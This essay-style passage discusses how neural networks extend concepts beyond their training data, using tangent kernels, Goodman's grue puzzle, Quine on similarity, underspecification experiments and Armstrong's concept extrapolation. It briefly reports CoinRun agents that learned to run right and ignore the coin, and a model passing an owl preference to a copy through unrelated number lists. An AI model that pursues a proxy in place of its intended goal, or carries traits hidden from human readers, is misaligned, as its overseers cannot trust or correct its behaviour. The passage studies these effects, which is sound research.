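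One clear example of failure is a network with six ReLU units, trained on the line $y = 2x + 1$ for inputs between 0 and 1.98. Each unit computes $\max(0, x - b)$ for its own threshold $b$. If one threshold starts at 2, that unit is inactive on every training input, so its gradient is zero and training never changes it. For inputs above 2, the unit becomes active and adds $a(x - 2)$ to the output, where $a$ is its random starting weight. With $a = 0.5$, that adds 4 at an input of 10. The test loss was higher with such a unit than in a network whose thresholds all started within the training range.

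In the path-kernel formula, this error comes from the untrained output $b(x)$, not from the sum over training examples. Training could not correct it because the relevant parameters had no effect on any training output. A network can therefore extrapolate badly because of a term that does not compare the new input with training examples.

### Whether the kernel form limits extrapolation

The experiments by Courtois and colleagues support their conclusion that nothing ensures a network trained by gradient descent will work on inputs unlike its training examples. They interpret their results as evidence for Domingos's view, arguing that such a network only interpolates between known examples. But the kernel form itself is not the obstacle, because some kernel machines extrapolate perfectly.

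Linear regression is the simplest counterexample. Its tangent kernel is the dot product $x \cdot x'$, and if the target is linear and the training inputs span the whole space, the trained model is correct at every distance from them. In two dimensions, training on $(1, 0)$ with label 1 and $(0, 1)$ with label $-1$ gives the function $x_1 - x_2$ everywhere. The ReLU network needed four examples to do the same, because its kernel allows a separate slope in each direction.

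The tailored network is a counterexample closer to practice. Gradient-based training produced both it and the larger variant, so a description in terms of path kernels applies to both. That description can't by itself explain why, on rows with 20 ones, one had an error of $10^{-7}$ and the other $10^{-2}$.

The kernel form implies less than Domingos infers. Far from the data, a kernel machine can only behave as the functions $K(\cdot, x_i)$ in its sum do. With a Gaussian kernel, it returns to its constant term. With the kernel $(1 + x \cdot x')^2$, it is a polynomial of degree two at any distance, so it can extend a parabola, which a ReLU network cannot. A kernel built from sines and cosines can continue a wave. Extrapolation succeeds if the true pattern is among the functions the kernel can produce and the examples are varied enough to identify it.

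For the infinitely wide ReLU network, we can check this before training, because its kernel is known in advance. For a network whose kernel changes, we can't use the path-kernel theorem to predict it. We also can't determine it from the outputs on the training examples. The tailored network and its larger variant both did well on rows with ten ones, and only tests on rows with 20 showed how differently they had extended the task.

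## Whether a learned similarity settles how a concept extends

On the kernel view, when two networks fit the same examples but extend them differently, the difference comes from the similarity each one uses. Philosophers debated whether similarity can guide prediction long before anyone measured a tangent kernel.

### Similar in what respect

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* that calling two things similar means little until we say in what respect. In one of his examples, a spectator at an airport may compare luggage by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner and destination. Which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and when.

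Counting shared properties can't show that some things are more alike than others. Goodman treats a property as a class of things, and in a universe of $n$ things, any two belong together to exactly $2^{n-2}$ classes, so every pair shares the same number of properties. We could count only the important properties, or weight them by importance, but Goodman replies that importance changes with context and interest.

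He applies this to prediction. Suppose that some measurements of pressure and volume all lie on a straight line. The next measurement will be like the earlier ones whether or not it lies on that line, because some curve passes through all of them and the new point as well. Whatever happens, the future will resemble the past in some way, so we can't predict it from resemblance alone.

His best-known illustration uses an invented colour word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain time $t$, or blue and not examined before $t$. All the emeralds examined before $t$ are both green and grue. The next one will match them whether it is green or blue, because a blue one would also be grue.

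In his essay "Natural Kinds", W. V. Quine (1969) answered this puzzle by saying that we expect the next emerald to be green because two green emeralds are more similar than two grue ones would be if only one of the grue ones were green. He admitted that this notion of similarity has a dubious scientific standing, but he thought that no learner could do without it. The encyclopedia article *Natural kind* quotes his example of an animal that, after being rewarded for responding to a red circle, responds to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Without "some such prior spacing of qualities", he argued, nobody could acquire a habit. In another passage, which *How Quine Perceives Perceptual Similarity* (2020) quotes, he explains that without such a spacing, a reinforced response would attach equally to every future episode.

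Kernels make Quine's point exact. We can turn Goodman's count of shared properties into a kernel by giving each thing one feature for every class, equal to 1 if the thing belongs to the class and 0 if it doesn't. The similarity of two different things is then always $2^{n-2}$, and the similarity of a thing to itself is twice that. Kernel regression on $m$ examples gives every new case the same prediction,

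$$f(x) = \frac{1}{m+1} \sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i.$$

With the labels 1, 1 and $-1$, this kernel machine fits its training examples perfectly but gives every new case the same value, 0.25. A learner that weights all possible respects equally can't generalise, so some respects have to count for more.

Quine also suggests, in a passage that appears in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), that natural selection shaped the weights in our sense of similarity, insofar as that sense fits the regularities of nature and makes our simple predictions succeed. This sense of similarity changes as a person grows up, and science eventually replaces it with standards based on theory. Goodman suspected that our habits of prediction shape what we count as similar, and that similarity doesn't guide prediction at all. A network whose kernel changes during training combines the two ideas, since it starts with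 one spacing of its inputs and learning to predict changes that spacing.

### Red balls and blue cubes

A kernel specifies the respects in which Goodman asked whether things are similar. Its features are the respects, and the scale of each feature determines how much that respect counts. The spectator, the pilot and the passenger would each have a different kernel for the same bags. In a network with several outputs, the similarity between two inputs can also differ from one output to another.

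Goodman's objection to similarity applies to this kind of answer. He argued that when we say two things are similar in having a certain property, we say only that they both have it, so the word "similar" is superfluous. He is right that the explanation lies in the properties, since we can calculate a kernel's predictions from its features and weights without mentioning similarity. We still need to explain why it has those weights.

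A small example shows how much depends on them. Let $x_1$ be the colour of a toy, with red as 1 and blue as $-1$, and let $x_2$ be its shape, with a ball as 1 and a cube as $-1$. The training examples are a red ball with label $+1$ and a blue cube with label $-1$. The model is

$$f(x) = \alpha w_1 x_1 + \beta w_2 x_2,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed and training adjusts $w_1$ and $w_2$, starting from zero. Its tangent kernel is

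$$K(x, x') = \alpha^2 x_1 x_1' + \beta^2 x_2 x_2',$$

so $\alpha^2$ is the weight of colour and $\beta^2$ the weight of shape.

Both examples push the parameters in the direction $(\alpha, \beta)$, and training stops when the labels fit, at $w_1 = \alpha / (\alpha^2 + \beta^2)$ and $w_2 = \beta / (\alpha^2 + \beta^2)$. A red cube is the input $(1, -1)$, and its output is

$$f(1, -1) = \frac{\alpha^2 - \beta^2}{\alpha^2 + \beta^2}.$$

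| Toy | $\alpha^2 = 3$, $\beta^2 = 1$ | $\alpha^2 = 1$, $\beta^2 = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Red ball (training) | +1 | +1 |
| Blue cube (training) | −1 | −1 |
| Red cube | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Blue ball | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The two models can represent the same functions, because $w_1$ and $w_2$ can make up for any difference in scale. Their training curves are also identical, as are their outputs for red balls and blue cubes throughout training, because the loss depends only on $\alpha^2 + \beta^2$, which is 4 in both. But their kernels differ. The similarity between a red ball and a red cube is 2 in one model and $-2$ in the other, so we know before training how each will extend the labels.

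The right answer depends on what the label means. If the label marks toys that roll, a red cube should get $-1$, and if it marks red toys, the cube should get $+1$. A single labelled red cube would determine the answer for both models, because only one choice of coefficients would then fit the examples.

The puzzle about emeralds has the same form. Let $x_1$ record whether a stone is green or blue, and $x_2$ whether it is grue or bleen, where "bleen" is "grue" with the two colours exchanged. The two features agree for every stone examined before $t$, and a green stone first examined later is the input $(1, -1)$. Quine's remark about green emeralds then means that $\alpha^2$ is larger than $\beta^2$ for people.

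In a network, earlier training can set the weights. The kernel that the two-factor model learned gave the first coordinate double weight, and under that kernel a red cube would get $\tfrac{1}{3}$.

A trained network can therefore easily give a definite answer about red cubes, but this does not show that another training run would give the same answer or that the answer is correct.

### Two continuations of a sine wave

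Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, showed the same effect in larger models. They trained networks with five hidden layers of 256 tanh units to predict $\sin x$ for inputs between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, then tested them between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. Some networks received $x$, and others received the pair $(\sin x, \cos x)$. They also tested TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables of data, without changing its parameters. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the average size of the target.

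| Model | Input | Error inside the range | Error outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | $x$ | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| Network | $(\sin x, \cos x)$ | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | $x$ | 0.2% | 226.2% |
| TabPFN | $(\sin x, \cos x)$ | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The networks trained on the two inputs had indistinguishable training losses, but their errors outside the training range differed by a factor of about 520. The sine and cosine pair works because $x$ and $x + 2\pi$ have the same sine and cosine. Any kernel built on these features treats $x$ and $x + 2\pi$ as identical, so the test range no longer lies outside the training range. The comparison favors the pair, since one of its two features is the right answer.

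How a concept extends also depends on the model that uses the features, because the model has a similarity of its own. In another test, Aguilar and colleagues used data on planets closer to their stars to predict the orbital periods of more distant ones. With the logarithms of distance and stellar mass as inputs, Kepler's third law becomes linear. Linear regression had an error of 3.8% on the distant planets, compared with 60.9% for a flexible network with the same inputs.

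They explain the sine result by pointing to other functions that fit the training range. One is the degree-nine polynomial that begins the infinite series for the sine. It stays within about 0.007 of the sine between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. The sine is zero at both $2\pi$ and $3\pi$, but the polynomial is about 11.9 at $2\pi$ and about 796 at $3\pi$.

Aguilar and colleagues gave data from the polynomial to TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model. Its forecast was 9.5% away from the sine and 99.8% away from the polynomial. The model continued the data as a wave whichever function had produced them, so the continuation came from its pretraining.

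They also prove a limit on what the data can reveal. Suppose that two candidate functions differ by $\varepsilon$ on the training range (as a root mean square), and that the $n$ training labels contain normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Any test based on these data must have, for at least one of the two functions, a probability of identifying it correctly of no more than

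$$\Phi\left( \frac{\sqrt{n}\, \varepsilon}{2\sigma} \right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 1$, the limit is 52% for 100 examples, hardly better than a coin toss, and 69% for 10,000. With a million examples it is almost 100%, so it no longer restricts anything. The proposition covers every possible test on the training range, including cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and scores it on the rest.

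The proposition doesn't explain the sine experiment. Aguilar and colleagues call the proposition vacuous there because the data had no noise, and exact values at enough points would rule out the polynomial. The data could distinguish the two functions, but nothing in the network's training favoured a wave over other smooth curves. The claim in their abstract that no criterion on the training range can reliably separate the candidates is therefore too strong for data with little noise.

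Cross-validation did make mistakes on such data. It chose the wave features in 81.3% of 300 trials and polynomials in the rest. Selecting by error on a narrow strip just beyond the training range gave the wave features every time. This works because the candidates' predictions start to diverge there, but it requires some labels from outside the range.

A model that fits better inside the range can even extend worse outside it. On an artificial task with periodic patterns in several coordinates, Aguilar and colleagues supplied wave features whose frequency was 10% too low. The error was 0.004 inside the range and 0.258 outside it, compared with 0.008 in both places for the correct frequency.

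### Agreement between training runs

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), the best-known discussion of such cases, made "underspecification" the usual name for the problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on familiar data but behave differently on other data. Even the random starting parameters may then determine which of these models someone ends up using.

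Aguilar and colleagues provide later evidence from medical images. They trained the same type of image network five times to recognise tumours in tissue from three hospitals, then tested it on tissue from another hospital that stains its samples differently. Their score is the probability that the network ranks a random tumour image above a random normal one. The score was about 0.998 for the familiar hospitals and averaged 0.754 for the new one, where it had a standard deviation of 0.059 between runs.

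Converting all images to the stain colours of a single training image raised the average to 0.984 and reduced the standard deviation to 0.001. A random change of colours with the same mathematical form lowered the average to 0.631, so the improvement depended on removing the right differences. The conversion left the stain with almost no effect on the similarity between images.

The sine networks that received $x$ itself had much more consistent errors. Their error outside the range was 155.9%, with a standard deviation of 4.0 over three runs. This suggests that the runs extended the wave in much the same wrong way, although networks with similar errors can make different predictions.

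| Model | Result outside the training range | Runs agree? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine, input $x$ | Error 155.9 ± 4.0% | Largely | No |
| Sine, input $(\sin x, \cos x)$ | Error 0.3 ± 0.3% | Yes | Yes |
| Tumours, original colours | Score 0.754 ± 0.059 | No | Often not |
| Tumours, standard colours | Score 0.984 ± 0.001 | Yes | Mostly |

Each of these networks gives a definite answer for every input. When runs disagree, that is a useful warning, since at most one of the conflicting answers can be right. Agreement is weaker evidence, because runs that share an architecture and training data may also share a mistake.

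### From repainted cars to new physics

Stuart Armstrong, who has worked on AI safety at Oxford and at the company Aligned AI, studies the problem and calls it concept extrapolation. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview by Daniel Filan, he defines it as extending a concept after the features that supported it no longer occur together. He calls this separation of features "model splintering".

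How clearly a concept extends to new cases is a matter of degree. A car painted a new colour is clearly still a car. Energy doesn't mean quite the same after Einstein as it did before, but the new concept clearly continues the old one. Temperature has more than one successor, including the derivative of energy with respect to entropy in physics and how hot or cold things feel. In Armstrong's view, the elements air and fire of ancient Greek physics have no real successor in modern theory. Filan objects that he still talks about air and fire, and that people mostly agree on what is air and what is water. Armstrong replies by asking whether the gas on another planet would count as air.

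A kernel machine returns a number in all of these cases, and the number doesn't show whether the concept has one continuation, several or none. The output of $+0.5$ for a red cube is a weighted average of two answers. The colour rule gives $+1$ and the shape rule gives $-1$, so with weights of 3 and 1 we get

$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times (+1) + \tfrac{1}{4} \times (-1) = +0.5.$$

Armstrong would have a system keep different interpretations of its training labels separate. His team published a benchmark of face images in which every smiling face carries the word "happy" and every other face the word "sad". The system is later given images in which the word and the expression don't match, and it has to produce several candidates for what the labels could have meant, one based on the faces and another on the words. Systems usually learn one rule and apply it everywhere instead. For example, agents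 trained in a simple video game called CoinRun, with the coin always at the far right, generally learned to run to the right and ignored the coin when it was somewhere else.

There are too many candidate features to list. In another of Armstrong's examples, each image shows either a zero above a zero or a one above a one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any curve of either digit would classify the images equally well. Armstrong's team found that unlabelled images can narrow the choice. If some of them show a zero above a one, the useful candidates are the top digit and the bottom digit. If they join the left half of one digit to the right half of another, different candidates matter. Unlabelled data can therefore show where a concept needs extending, but not how to extend it. For example, a pile of unlabelled red cubes would show that colour and shape don't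 always go together, but not which of them the label follows.

Filan put a version of the grue problem to Armstrong. The record of Bitcoin transactions keeps getting longer, so every day brings a situation that has never occurred before. Someone who wants a high bank balance might want it only until the record reaches a certain length, and want a low balance from then on. Armstrong answered that we should ignore such reversals unless there is evidence for one, as we do in empirical matters.

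This is essentially Quine's answer, and it assumes a similarity in which the length of the record hardly counts. Armstrong accepts that human judgement separates relevant changes from irrelevant ones here. A system without this judgement would have to get the weights from somewhere else.

He also suggests combining the candidates cautiously, so that the result is acceptable under each. This can work if they have different goals, such as more art and longer lives, but not if one is the exact opposite of the other. He thinks no theory shows that concept extrapolation must succeed or that it must fail, so he considers this mainly a question for experiments.

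### Whether networks converge on the same similarity

Perhaps training produces suitable weights on its own when the data are rich enough. A large collection of text and photographs contains red cubes and blue balls, so fewer features remain perfectly correlated. Networks and people also have to predict the same world. If Quine is right that selection for successful prediction shaped the human sense of similarity, then training for successful prediction might produce a similar one in networks.

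The evidence for this view concerns agreement between models. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) recounts that Huh and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in 2024. It holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in architecture, training data, or whether they process images or text. Experiments supported it by showing that more capable models agree more with each other.

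Researchers compare two models by giving both the same inputs and checking which inputs have similar hidden activations in each model. These activations determine only part of the tangent kernel. One measure is how many of an input's nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Another, centred kernel alignment, compares the full tables of similarities between inputs, after adjusting each table to average zero. It equals 1 if the adjusted tables are proportional.

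Gröger and colleagues argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that two artefacts distort such scores. The score that two unrelated models get by chance depends on their width, and choosing the best match among many layers inflates the scores of deep models. After they corrected for both, agreement about neighbours remained, but agreement about overall geometry largely disappeared. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the correction itself can cause this loss of agreement, because it is applied to the maximum score over layers. It concludes that global convergence remains an open question.

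*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found a centred kernel alignment of 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between models with random parameters. High scores can therefore come from a shared architecture, so we can't interpret them without a baseline. The lower score after training doesn't prove that the models came to agree less about concepts, since networks with random parameters have no learned concepts to agree on. The paper also reports that the remaining agreement is concentrated in how the models process their input, and that it is strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning fails.

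Goodman's question about the respects in which things are similar also applies to the claim that different models' representations converge. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that we can't judge whether this claim is true without specifying what is being compared and which differences don't matter. If two representations count as the same whenever some linear transformation turns one into the other, then with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 units in each model, almost any two will pass, because there are more units than inputs to match. If all distances must be equal, models of different designs will generally fail.

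Even if two models rank all neighbours identically, they may extend a concept differently. In the example with toys, a red cube is closer to a red ball than to a blue cube whenever colour has more weight than shape. With weights of 3 and 1 the red cube gets $+0.5$, which is a fairly clear answer, but with weights of 1.2 and 1 it gets $+0.09$, which is almost undecided. A third feature that pointed the other way could change the sign in one model and not in the other.

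There is also evidence that the similarity a network learns is specific to that network. Lists of numbers passed a preference for owls from one copy of a model to another, though no human reader would connect those lists with owls. *From Plato to Aristotle* likewise finds that the training procedure and objective determine what independently trained models reliably agree on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that larger models may seem more aligned only because they offer more opportunities for accidental matches. It suggests that developing a stronger version of the hypothesis would require examining how models use their representations in tasks.

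Models can also agree with each other without agreeing with people, and human concepts don't cover every case. Armstrong points out that the idea of human rights extends easily because the line between humans and other animals is fairly clear. If large numbers of Neanderthals were still alive, people would have to decide whether the idea covers them, and a network whose similarity exactly matched ours would have the same uncertainty.

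### New theories and old ones

The physicist Steve Hsu applied the kernel view to original thought in a blog post about Domingos's theorem. The post's opening appears in Machine Learning Times' *Gradient Descent Models Are Kernel Machines (Deep Learning)* (2021). He argues that a network is unlikely to do well on an example that its kernel places far from all its training examples, unless the process that generates the data imposes some regularity. But he leaves open the possibility that such a system could come up with something new. A novel theory may still resemble known ones in some abstract way, and a kernel can include that kind of similarity.

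The sine experiment gives a small example of this. The input $5\pi/2$ lies well outside the training range, but its wave features have the same values as those of $\pi/2$, so it is new in one respect and familiar in another. But the researchers supplied those features. Aguilar and colleagues also tested whether networks could find a useful similarity themselves, in a task where the label depended only on a position's place in a repeating cycle. With an encoding that had the right period built in, the error on later positions was at most about 0.2%. With encodings that had to learn the period, it was at least 5.5% and often far higher, even though some of them could have represented the right answer. A network may therefore be able to represent an abstract similarity that training doesn't find.

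Goodman's argument also applies to Hsu's reading. Every new theory resembles the old ones in some respect, including the false ones. An abstract similarity can explain a discovery only if the kernel gave it enough weight before anyone knew the answer. One could test this by training a model only on the physics of an earlier period and checking whether its kernel places the theory that later succeeded closer to the known theories than it places the failed rivals.
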